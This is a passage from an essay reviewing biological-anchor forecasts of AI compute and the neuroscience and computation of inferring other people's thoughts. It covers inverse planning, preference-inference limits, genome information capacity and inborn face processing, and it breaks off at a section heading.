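Budgets, hardware and methods all improve over time, so developers can afford more computation and need less of it. The number of FLOP needed with 2020 methods is hard to estimate, and Cotra used biology to do it. She started from 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving one spike a second at one FLOP per spike, and often raised the result tenfold to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, her resulting anchors ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

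The lifetime anchor is at the bottom of that range. Anchors based on neural networks are in the middle. They assume that a larger network needs more training examples, and they also depend on how long the network must work before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Suppose a network runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ examples. If one second of work on each example is enough to tell, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If each example is a task that takes a day, or about 10⁵ seconds, training takes 10³⁴ FLOP.

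The evolution anchor is much larger. It is an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. It would apply if developers had no better way to find a brain's inborn design than to repeat evolution's search.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reject the evolution anchor because they think the human genome, at only a few billion bits, is too small to contain the results of so much computation. But finding a short answer can take a great deal of computation, as finding the prime factors of a large number does.

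A better reply is that engineers can search more cleverly than evolution did. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec guessed that evolution needed no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments to produce intelligence, and that information technology was making the same progress about ten million times as fast. Both numbers are very rough, but it seems very unlikely that developers would have to repeat all of evolution's experiments.

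Cotra combined the anchors into a range of dates centred on the 2050s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, attacked this approach in a 2021 dialogue, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, quotes an exchange Yudkowsky wrote with an imaginary spokesman for the organisation. The spokesman says that an estimate based on evolution was too high because training by gradient descent takes less computation than evolutionary search. But if one new method can make an estimate obsolete, later methods could do the same to newer estimates.

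Alexander was most persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all and that progress is more likely to come from unpredictable changes of method than from steady improvement. These arguments mostly make the date of AI's arrival more uncertain. Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that AI would come sooner than the report said.

Karnofsky replied that the framework was better at setting bounds than at pinpointing a date. Its forecasts assume that developers will build AI by brute-force trial and error, and he thought it almost certain that they would build it some other way. But if brute force would be affordable by a certain year, AI will probably exist by then, because people will take a cheaper route if they find one. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up the most interesting part of the forecast, the likely date, since a bound in the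 2050s is compatible with AI arriving in 2027.

Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credited Cotra with seeing that larger models and more computation would produce the current boom, and judged that her assumptions had mostly held up better than her critics'. But he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible and wrote that the dates under discussion now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022. The event hasn't happened yet, so her forecast can only be compared with newer forecasts.

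The reply *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky's objection to the method still stands, and that Cotra was badly wrong about the hard part of the problem, the computation AI would require. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, has praised her model and reportedly based that forecast on it, but he replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation required. He kept the part that tracks budgets, prices and better methods, which doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power.

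### A sceptical forecast from a higher figure

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, use the brain to argue that transformative AGI is unlikely by 2043. In an entry to an Open Philanthropy contest, they gave it a 0.4 percent chance. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work for no more than a person would cost, with robots where the work needs them. They estimate the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and conclude that running a machine as capable as a person would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023, compared with their target of $25 an hour.

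The paper misreads Carlsmith when it says his methods converge on 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, a range that would include its own figure. His preferred range ends at 10¹⁷. The paper treats his middle estimate, 10¹⁵, as the minimum, and treats 10²¹, which he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed, as an ordinary high estimate. It also describes the range as the computation that occurs in the brain, whereas Carlsmith estimates how much would be enough to do the brain's tasks.

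They reach their own figure by multiplying 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ by about 1,000, because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, and by another 100, because neurons compute even when they don't fire. They say that Carlsmith misses the computation between firings, but he budgets separately for firing decisions. Their point about complexity is more serious, but it relies on the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues. The size of that network is only an upper bound, so it is a weak basis for a central estimate.

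At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, the price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume for large-scale use works out to $2.50 an hour, a tenth of their target, so hardware would already have been cheap enough when they wrote. Their overall probability would still be low, because they multiply ten probabilities together and low running costs are only one of them, at 16 percent. Raising that to certainty lifts the total from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. A smaller computing requirement would also make it easier to manufacture enough chips, a step they put at 46 percent. If that were also certain, the total would be about 5 percent.

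Much of the remaining doubt concerns learning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a faster computer can't speed up a lesson that has to happen in the real world. A robot chef that must taste each soufflé before adjusting the recipe can't get through a hundred any faster than a human chef. If machines had to learn every job this way, they might need 20 to 30 years of training after they were invented. Simulations or many robots sharing what they learn could shorten this, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40 percent chance that a method of this kind will work in time. That may be too pessimistic, since one trained system can be copied any number of times, but an estimate of the brain's speed wouldn't settle whether it is.

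They give only an 80 percent chance that the computing power AI requires is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. Even with a perfect measurement of the brain, the top of that range would be a hundred million times the bottom.

### Counting possible digital minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* divides the world's future computing power by Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to estimate how many AI systems with minds could run at once. It defines a digital mind by traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether such a system would be conscious. In its moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s in 2030. If a thousandth of that capacity goes to digital minds, the result is:

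6 × 10²³ ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 600,000 minds

Using a whole human brain as the unit may overstate the computing power a mind needs. The report notes that much of the brain controls the body, and suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the part that matters to having a mind. As another unit, it uses the small language model Llama 2 7B, which needs only 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP to process 100 tokens. If one such model running at 100 tokens a second counts as a mind, the same hardware could support over 400 million minds.

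One of the report's main conclusions is that computing power probably won't limit the number of digital minds, but this depends partly on how much each mind needs. A separate calculation based on likely demand gives an average forecast of 265 million minds in 2030. If they all ran at once and each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they would use more than 40 percent of the capacity in the moderate scenario, though the report considers 10 percent a very high share. If each needed only as much as the smaller model, they would use less than 0.1 percent. Many would be idle at any given moment, which lowers the computing power needed, but there could still be too few chips for brain-sized minds.

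The report describes 10¹⁵ as the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's abilities in a brain-like way. Carlsmith's main estimate doesn't require the method to be brain-like, although his best guess for one particular kind of brain model is about the same. His figure can help estimate how many programs with human abilities the hardware could run, whether or not they are conscious. If 10¹⁵ is enough for one such program, the hardware could run at least that many.

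## What inferring other people's thoughts requires

A machine fast enough to do everything the brain does would still need a method for working out what people think. In *What Am I Thinking About You?* (Humphries, 2014), the MIT neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe describes a woman who goes to her boss's office expecting a promotion and loses her job instead. The next day, a friend sees her in the street with a huge smile. She may be putting on a brave face, or she may be relieved that she can now move across the continent to live with her boyfriend. The friend may not be able to tell which from the smile alone. He has to work out what she wanted, what she believed and what has changed.

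### The tasks and the brain regions

The friend also has to recognise her, follow her gaze, judge her mood, remember how well they know each other, and say something before the silence becomes awkward. *Seven computations of the social brain* (Molapour, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) divides social cognition somewhat differently, into seven kinds of computation, including sending signals, learning from others and pursuing status. The brain does these in parallel, over times ranging from milliseconds to years. The table matches the tasks in Saxe's example to the brain regions researchers most often link to them.

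| Task | In the example | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading faces, gaze and movement | Recognising her and seeing the smile | Fusiform and occipital face areas for identity, superior temporal sulcus for expression and gaze |
| Attributing beliefs and goals | Working out whether she wanted the job | Temporoparietal junction, medial prefrontal cortex, temporal poles |
| Judging emotion | Telling relief from a brave face | Amygdala for threat, plus the circuits behind the observer's own emotions |
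| Tracking relationships and norms | Knowing whether a question would be rude | Medial prefrontal and medial parietal cortex, front of the temporal lobes |
| Choosing a response in time | Congratulating or consoling her | No single region, since perception, language and movement all contribute |

The evidence for these connections comes from brain damage, recordings of single cells and brain scans. According to *The social brain?*, monkeys with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, become socially isolated. Cells in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, respond to facial expression and gaze direction. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Leslie Brothers proposed an early model of a "social brain" made up of such regions, according to *Social Brain Perspectives on the Social and Evolutionary Neuroscience of Human Language*. Researchers later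 added the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, because scans showed that it becomes active when people think about mental states. The temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, responds to descriptions of a person's thoughts but not of their appearance.

### Whether these regions compute anything specifically social

A brain region that becomes active when people think about one another may also do other work. If it responds to both smiling faces and money, it may respond to anything pleasant. Lockwood, Apps and Chang (2020), in *Is There a ‘Social’ Brain?*, try to sort out such cases using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between a system's goal, the rule it follows and the physical parts that carry out the rule. A bird's goal is to fly, its rule is to flap, and its parts are feathers. Lockwood and colleagues propose calling a mental process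 socially specific only if its rule or its brain tissue differs from that of a comparable process that has nothing to do with other people.

The best evidence for specialised tissue comes from the anterior cingulate gyrus, a ridge within the anterior cingulate cortex. In one experiment, monkeys chose whether to give a reward to themselves, to another monkey or to neither. Many cells in the gyrus responded when the other monkey received the reward, and some responded only then. Damage to the gyrus reduces monkeys' attention to social information but doesn't change how they react to a snake. In the corresponding part of the rat brain, 27 percent of the cells in one study responded only to another rat's pain, and 12 percent only to the rat's own. Markus Meister doubted that neuroscientists could assign a role to this part of the brain. The recordings partly answer that doubt by showing which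 events the cells respond to, but they don't show what the cells calculate.

When people learn what rewards someone else, their brains seem to use the same rule as when they learn what rewards themselves. Under this rule, the brain compares the outcome with what it expected and adjusts the expectation by some fraction of the difference. The gyrus may therefore contain specialised cells that follow a general-purpose rule.

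Theory of mind is the best candidate for a specialised rule. Lockwood and colleagues describe studies in which one player, the employee, chose whether to work or shirk, while another, the employer, chose whether to inspect. A model that tracked only which choices had been rewarded predicted the employees' behaviour less well than one that also accounted for how their choices would influence the employer. Activity in the temporoparietal junction and the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex matched the second model. But these studies had no equally complicated task without another person, so the same regions might also perform similar computations when people monitor their own thoughts.

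Such a control is difficult to design because people may treat a computer opponent as if it had a mind, and they react differently to the same moving dots when told that the dots recorded a human movement. Until someone finds a convincing control, it remains possible that a machine needs only general methods of learning and planning, applied to people, and no special social program.

### Working backwards from actions

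Psychologists have a more exact account of what this calculation might be than of where the brain does it. A person who plans starts with goals and beliefs and arrives at an action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, suggest that an observer runs this process in reverse, asking which goals and beliefs would have made the action sensible. With beliefs included, the rule is:

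P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The left side is the probability that the person has a particular goal and belief, given what they did. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each possible combination of goal and belief, then scales the results to add up to 1. The first term is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act this way. The second, called the prior, is the probability of that goal and belief before the observer saw the action.

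Suppose two people see the dismissed woman smile. One is a colleague who knows only that she had hoped for promotion. The other is a close friend who knows how much she misses her boyfriend. They agree that the probability of a smile is 0.3 if she wanted the job and believes she should hide her disappointment. They also agree that it is 0.8 if she wanted to leave and believes she is now free to go. They disagree only about how likely each explanation was before they saw her smile.

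| Explanation | Chance of a smile | Colleague, before | Colleague, after | Friend, before | Friend, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the job, hides her disappointment | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Wanted to leave, believes she is free to go | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

For the colleague, the two products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and 0.27 is 77 percent of their sum. The smile raises both observers' estimates of the probability that she is relieved, but the colleague still thinks she is hiding her disappointment and the friend thinks she is happy. Neither miscalculated, and calculating faster or to more decimal places would not make them agree.

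The chance of an action also depends on what else the person could have done. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. If the dot went around a wall that had a gap leading straight to goal B, viewers thought B was unlikely to be its goal. When the wall had no gap, the same path didn't make B seem less likely. An observer therefore has to consider actions the other person didn't take, which means planning from that person's position.

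One proposal is that people infer others' thoughts by reusing their own planning system. Mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, seemed to be the mechanism. However, *Understanding the Goals of Everyday Instrumental Actions Is Primarily Linked to Object* reports that researchers have had less success in linking this activity to understanding goals, and that many studies link such understanding to other regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex. In an experiment described in *What Are They Up To?*, people's prior expectations interacted with what they saw of a movement when they judged its purpose. So even if observers imitate a movement internally, they still use their prior expectations to interpret it.

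### How closely the model matches people's judgements

The maze model assumed that the dot knew where everything was, so it couldn't represent a false belief. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, removed this assumption. Their model also calculates what the person can see from each position and how seeing it would change the person's beliefs:

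P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

They tested it with a story about lunch. A student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and looks behind a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck, then turns around and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected the Mexican truck to be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model infers the same thing. The walk took effort, so he must have hoped for something better than Korean food, and he turned back when he saw that it wasn't there.

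In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. In the second, 176 people watched someone search for food carts that only he could see, and judged where the carts were. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
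|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the person knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The last row comes from a simple statistical rule that doesn't represent thoughts. It predicted people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, and in the 2009 maze study a similar rule scored 0.96 against 0.97 for the best model. So in simple scenes, watching where someone goes is often enough. The rule did much worse on desires and on the hidden carts, even though the researchers fitted 10 weights for it in the first experiment and 48 in the second. For the full model, they refitted only a setting for how reliably people choose the best action.

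The 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the variation in those ratings was between seven basic types of scene, such as going straight to the nearest truck or checking behind the building first. Within each type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to people's desire ratings. The researchers also left out five scenes in which the behaviour made no sense for a rational person, although interpreting odd behaviour is a large part of understanding people.

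All these scores measure agreement with observers, not accuracy. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there were no real desires to check the inferences against. The results support inverse planning as a description of how adults judge simple movements, but don't show that the method would correctly read a real person. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* notes that these models would have to represent and compute more to handle social emotions. To recognise relief, for instance, an observer has to compare what happened with something the person had feared but that didn't happen.

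### What it costs to think about what others think

An inverse-planning program has to work out what a person would do under each combination of goals and beliefs it considers. Finding the best plan for someone with incomplete information is intractable in general, which means the computation becomes impractical as problems get larger. But good approximations exist for some problems with millions of possible states. Baker and colleagues used such approximations in 2017 and left open how the brain might solve the problem. One possibility they raise is that a neural network could learn to guess the answer quickly, avoiding most of the calculation in familiar situations.

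Their model has an observer who thinks about a person who doesn't think about anyone. Real conversations often need more levels than that. Suppose that Tom's boss might believe any of ten things about why Tom was late. To consider what the boss believes, Tom has ten possibilities to weigh. If Maria wonders what Tom thinks the boss believes, and there are also ten possibilities for Tom's own view of the matter, she has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations. In general, with k possible states at each of d levels, exact reasoning has to consider:

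k × k × … × k (d times) = k^d combinations

With ten states, three levels give 1,000 combinations. With 1,000 states, three levels give a billion and five give 10¹⁵. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough for the whole brain, but checking each combination would take many operations because each involves a planning problem. The formula gives a worst case. What Tom thinks and what he thinks his boss thinks are usually related, so a good program could skip most combinations.

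People avoid much of this computation by stopping early. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that way picks 22. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to zero, but few people get that far. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted behaviour in many games. In their model, that average means roughly four in five players use two steps or fewer.

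These games involve strangers and abstract payoffs, so they may understate what people can manage with friends. Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, who believes that the morning star is not nearly as beautiful as Julie wants him to think she is. Most readers can follow that easily, but Baker and colleagues don't know whether their approach can be extended to it. Lockwood and colleagues also report that people facing an opponent who reasoned about them did better when the experimenters presented the task as hide-and-seek than when they presented it as gambling.

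Thinking further ahead doesn't always help. Suppose our phone call drops. If I expect you to call back, I should wait, and if you expect me to wait, you should call. But it is just as consistent for me to call while you wait. Game theorists call each of these an equilibrium, because neither of us would do better by changing plans alone. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* observes that theories of this kind typically leave many solutions, so something else has to determine which one people choose. A computer could list both equilibria instantly, but the list wouldn't determine whether it should call or wait. Two friends usually manage because the one who called first calls again, a habit that neither could have deduced from the other's goals.

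### Why more computation doesn't replace prior knowledge

Inferring what someone wants from his behaviour is difficult because people make mistakes in pursuing their goals. A man who keeps smoking may want to quit but lack the willpower, or he may simply enjoy smoking. To infer his goals from his behaviour, an observer needs to know how well he pursues them, but to find that out she needs to know his goals.

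Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. At least three absurd explanations therefore fit everything the smoker ever does:

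- He wants nothing, and his planner simply produces these actions.
- He is perfectly rational, and what he wants is to perform exactly these actions.
- He wants the opposite, and always chooses the worst available means of getting it.

Watching him for longer doesn't help, because the explanations agree about what he will do in every situation. Preferring the simplest one, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't rule out the absurd explanations, because they are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Any explanation that fits has to generate the man's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program.

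The sensible explanation also has no advantage over its exact opposite. If a reward function and planner fit the man's behaviour, the reversed pair fits it equally well, and its description is only two minus signs longer.

The proof assumes that the observer knows everything about the person's behaviour and surroundings, which no real observer does. It also requires a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations like reversing a sign take only a short program. Without this condition the result can fail, because someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. The final step, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human error would need. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate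 more than how much they will pay for wine, and the account would have to include the size of each effect. People also disagree, both across cultures and within them, about which behaviour is rational.

An observer could get around the problem by treating apparent errors as the best use of limited brainpower, and so still assume rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly evolution's. They see more promise in a program that starts from the assumption that people are mostly rational, then adjusts its model of their planning to fit systematic mistakes. The program's success would depend on that starting assumption, so it would not contradict the theorem.

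The result matters more for helping people than for predicting them. All three explanations of the smoker correctly predict that he will light another cigarette, so a machine could forecast this without choosing among them. But it would need to choose in order to decide whether to hide his cigarettes, because the explanations give completely different accounts of what he wants. Helping, consoling and apologising all depend on what the other person wants.

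People do make such judgements every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. The theorem supports the need for shared assumptions, but it doesn't determine how detailed they are or how much of them is inborn. A fairly small assumption, such as that people usually avoid pain and choose sensible means, might rule out the most absurd explanations, and people could learn the rest from experience. A machine would have to get that assumption from its designers or from the judgements people make about one another, because it couldn't learn it from behaviour alone, however much computing power it had.

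### Whether social life explains the size of the brain

If understanding others is so demanding, that may be why people have such large brains. The social brain hypothesis, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar did much to develop, holds that primates evolved large brains to cope with life in groups. Species with relatively more cortex tend to live in larger groups, and extending that trend to humans gives a group of about 150. *A Mechanistic Model of Human Recall of Social Network Structure* reports empirical support for that number but adds that it may be too low, because people can remember more relationships by using shortcuts. For instance, they assume that two friends of the same person know each other, or they remember that someone is a cousin and reconstruct the rest.

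In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), Alex DeCasien and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a much larger sample of primates. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size but their measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters tended to have larger brains than leaf-eaters. This could be because finding ripe fruit takes more memory and planning, or because fruit provides more energy to run a large brain.

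This is good evidence against the claim that group size drove brain growth across primates. It is weaker evidence about humans, because they are one species with an unusual social life. Group size is also a crude measure of how much thinking a group requires, since two monkeys who deceive each other may face a harder social problem than animals in a large herd.

Keeping track of relationships also takes little storage. A group of 150 has 150 × 149 ÷ 2 = 11,175 pairs, so at one byte per pair, a computer could record how each pair gets on in about 11 kilobytes. Recording what every member thinks about every pair would take about 1.7 megabytes. Both figures are far below the 100 million megabytes that Moravec estimated for the brain's memory. If social life does require a large brain, it is probably because interpreting people is demanding, and group size is a poor measure of that work.

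### A figure for social cognition alone

There is no defensible FLOP/s figure for social cognition. Estimating one, whether by counting signals or by scaling up from a program, requires knowing what share of the brain is used for social cognition, and nobody knows that. We can't infer the share from brain evolution, because even if social life had caused the whole increase in brain size, people could now be using the added tissue for other purposes.

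Inverse planning describes the calculation more exactly than any other approach, but it doesn't give a figure either. Suppose that checking one explanation takes a million operations. An observer who checks ten explanations every second needs 10⁷ FLOP/s. One who considers 1,000 possibilities at each of three levels checks a billion combinations every second and needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, and nobody has measured how many explanations people consider or how much computation they use for each.

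That leaves only the whole-brain estimates as a ceiling, and they apply to a program that already contains the necessary knowledge.

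## Which social knowledge is inborn and which is learned

The friend who met the dismissed woman in the street knew about her boyfriend because she had told him. It is less obvious how he knew that people want things, act on what they believe, and sometimes smile to hide disappointment. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that nobody could work all of this out from behaviour alone, part of it may be inborn, meaning that it develops without the specific experience it concerns. Inborn traits can appear long after birth, as beards do. Newborns may also have already learned some of what they know, since babies can hear their mothers' voices in the womb.

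### What fits in a genome

The human genome is a string of about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes

The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. If each had only two possible settings, listing them all would take 10¹⁴ bits, about 17,000 times as many as the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, considers a more realistic list, which records the neuron that each synapse leads to. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits:

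10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body.

A genome can be large enough to specify the wiring of a small nervous system. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, and a table of the connections among its 302 neurons would need only about 90,000. Moravec made a similar comparison for insects, which he estimated to have 100,000 neurons and a genome of a few hundred million bits. A 300-million-bit genome would provide 3,000 bits per neuron, enough to name about 180 partners for each. He concluded that insects are wired from birth, while the human brain starts out as mostly regular structure that learning carves into shape.

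So parents can't pass on an adult mind, and nobody is born knowing their friends' faces, the vocabulary of Portuguese or what to say at a funeral. But the calculation limits only the length of the genome's description, and a short description can specify something complicated. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. *The Genomic Code*, a 2024 paper, similarly treats the genome as a compressed model that each organism unpacks as it develops. Inherited behavior can be elaborate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the kind of burrow typical of its own species.

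The basic calculation for inferring what others think and want may also be compact. The rule for inverse planning fits on one line. If a program that applied it ran to 3,000 lines of 40 characters, it would take about a million bits, or one six-thousandth of the genome's capacity. Cells don't run such programs, and building the same ability out of neurons might take far more information. Still, the size of the genome doesn't rule out an inborn ability to understand minds. It is equally possible that people inherit something much less specific, such as a tendency to look at faces, some pleasure in being smiled at, and rules for changing synapses with experience.

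### Growing networks from small genomes

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability can survive this kind of compression. They used one artificial neural network as the brain and a much smaller one as its genome. They gave every neuron in the large network a label of ones and zeros, representing the chemical markers that help real neurons find their partners. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them.

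The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, and used this imperfect copy as the large network's new starting point. After many repetitions, the small network could generate a large one that already performed the task. The table shows how well the large network did before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
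|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten kinds | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on either task. So a short description can produce a network that is skilled from the start, at least for simple tasks and with far less compression than the 600,000-fold the human brain would need. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar success on two memory tasks with networks whose signals loop back.

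The inherited skill helped less with new tasks than Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped. The photograph network started ahead but then learned no faster than one that started from scratch. The digit network was slightly worse than an untrained one at learning to recognise clothing, as if it first had to forget the digits. Inheritance did help when they transferred only the first two layers of the photograph network to reading house numbers, but transferring the last two layers did harm.

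These experiments used toy problems, and gradient descent rather than evolution. But the results suggest why detailed inborn knowledge could be a handicap to a species whose members must cope with whatever society they are born into. An inherited edge detector is useful almost anywhere, but customs such as table manners vary between societies, so inherited ones would often be wrong.

### Four accounts of the division

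Nativists, such as the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, think a large share of social knowledge is inborn. Spelke argues that infants have a few systems of core knowledge, including one for objects and one for agents, and that the system for agents leads them to expect people to pursue goals efficiently. She relies on experiments like one by Gergely and colleagues (1995), who showed 12-month-olds a circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. After the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer at the same jump, which was now unnecessary, than at a straight path. The expectation of efficient action is close to inverse planning's assumption that people act sensibly, but one-year-olds may have learned it from watching people.

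Alan Leslie proposed a mechanism specialised for representing beliefs. Ruffman and Perner (2005) summarise his view in *Do infants really understand false belief?* He holds that the mechanism matures during the second year of life, and that three-year-olds fail the Sally–Anne task because they can't yet suppress what they themselves know about the marble. Renée Baillargeon also attributes their failure to the demands of the task, since the child has to understand a question and choose an answer as well as track a belief.

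Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman compare the child to a scientist. In their account, a toddler begins with a simple theory that people want things and go after them. This theory can't explain why a father who wants his keys searches the wrong drawer, and after enough such failures the child revises it to include beliefs. If they are right, children should come to understand other people in steps whose timing depends on the evidence available. Wellman and his colleagues found such steps in preschoolers. Most American children grasp that people can hold different opinions before they grasp that someone can be ignorant of a fact, while Chinese children tend to learn these in the opposite order.

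Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith (2014) compare reading minds to reading print. Adults teach both, and a child without teachers would not invent either in full. Literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, but writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a region for it. By the same reasoning, the temporoparietal junction's response to stories about beliefs doesn't show that its function is inborn. Heyes and Frith accept that infants have some automatic sensitivity to what others see and do, and think teaching builds on it.

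Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the inborn part is mostly what people want. In his view, the cortex and several other large structures, which he estimates make up 96 percent of the brain's volume, learn their contents from scratch. Older structures, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, steer this learning by supplying rewards and reflexes. This arrangement can be encoded in a small genome, but genes can't attach a reward to the thought "my friend is sad" if nobody can predict which neurons will represent it. Byrnes suggests that the older structures detect crude cues, such as a face or a cry, and other circuits learn which patterns in the cortex usually accompany them. Eventually the learned thought can trigger the inborn reaction when no face or cry is present.

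All four accounts include both inheritance and learning. They differ most on the concept of belief. Nativists think children already have this concept or that it matures in them, while proponents of the other accounts think children have to acquire it.

### Faces

Johnson and colleagues (1991) moved simple drawings slowly across the view of babies in their first hour of life. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing with features arranged like a face than to follow a scrambled one. They had seen almost no faces by then, so the preference is probably inborn. It is crude and faded during the second month. Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed a two-system explanation in which structures beneath the cortex direct the baby's eyes towards faces, and the cortex then learns about faces from what the baby sees.

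Sugita (2008) raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces, by having their carers wear masks. When the monkeys then saw photographs, they preferred faces to other objects and could tell similar faces apart, whether monkey or human. He then let some of them see only human faces for a month and others only monkey faces. Afterwards, each group was good at telling apart faces of the kind it had seen and poor at the other kind. Monkeys thus seem to inherit a broad ability to process faces, which experience narrows to the kind they see.

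Arcaro and colleagues (2017) got a different result from a similar experiment. Brain scans of three monkeys raised without seeing faces showed none of the face-selective patches that normal monkeys have, but did show patches that responded to hands. The monkeys also looked more at hands than at faces. They had often seen their keepers' hands during feeding and play.

Zador, writing two years later, cites face-deprived monkeys' preference for faces as evidence that experience builds on inborn circuits. The scans make it less likely that one of those circuits is a ready-made face area in the cortex. They fit better with Johnson and Morton's proposal that an animal develops its face area by looking at faces. But the two monkey experiments gave conflicting results on whether deprived monkeys prefer faces at all. An early preference might fade in monkeys that never see a face, as it does in human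 babies who do see them, but this is a guess.

A liking for baby talk is another candidate for an inborn bias towards people. ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once, tested it in 67 of them and found that infants prefer the high, melodic speech that many adults use with babies. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference was stronger among infants growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings. Experience had therefore already shaped the preference by the time the infants were tested.

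### What infants expect of someone who is mistaken

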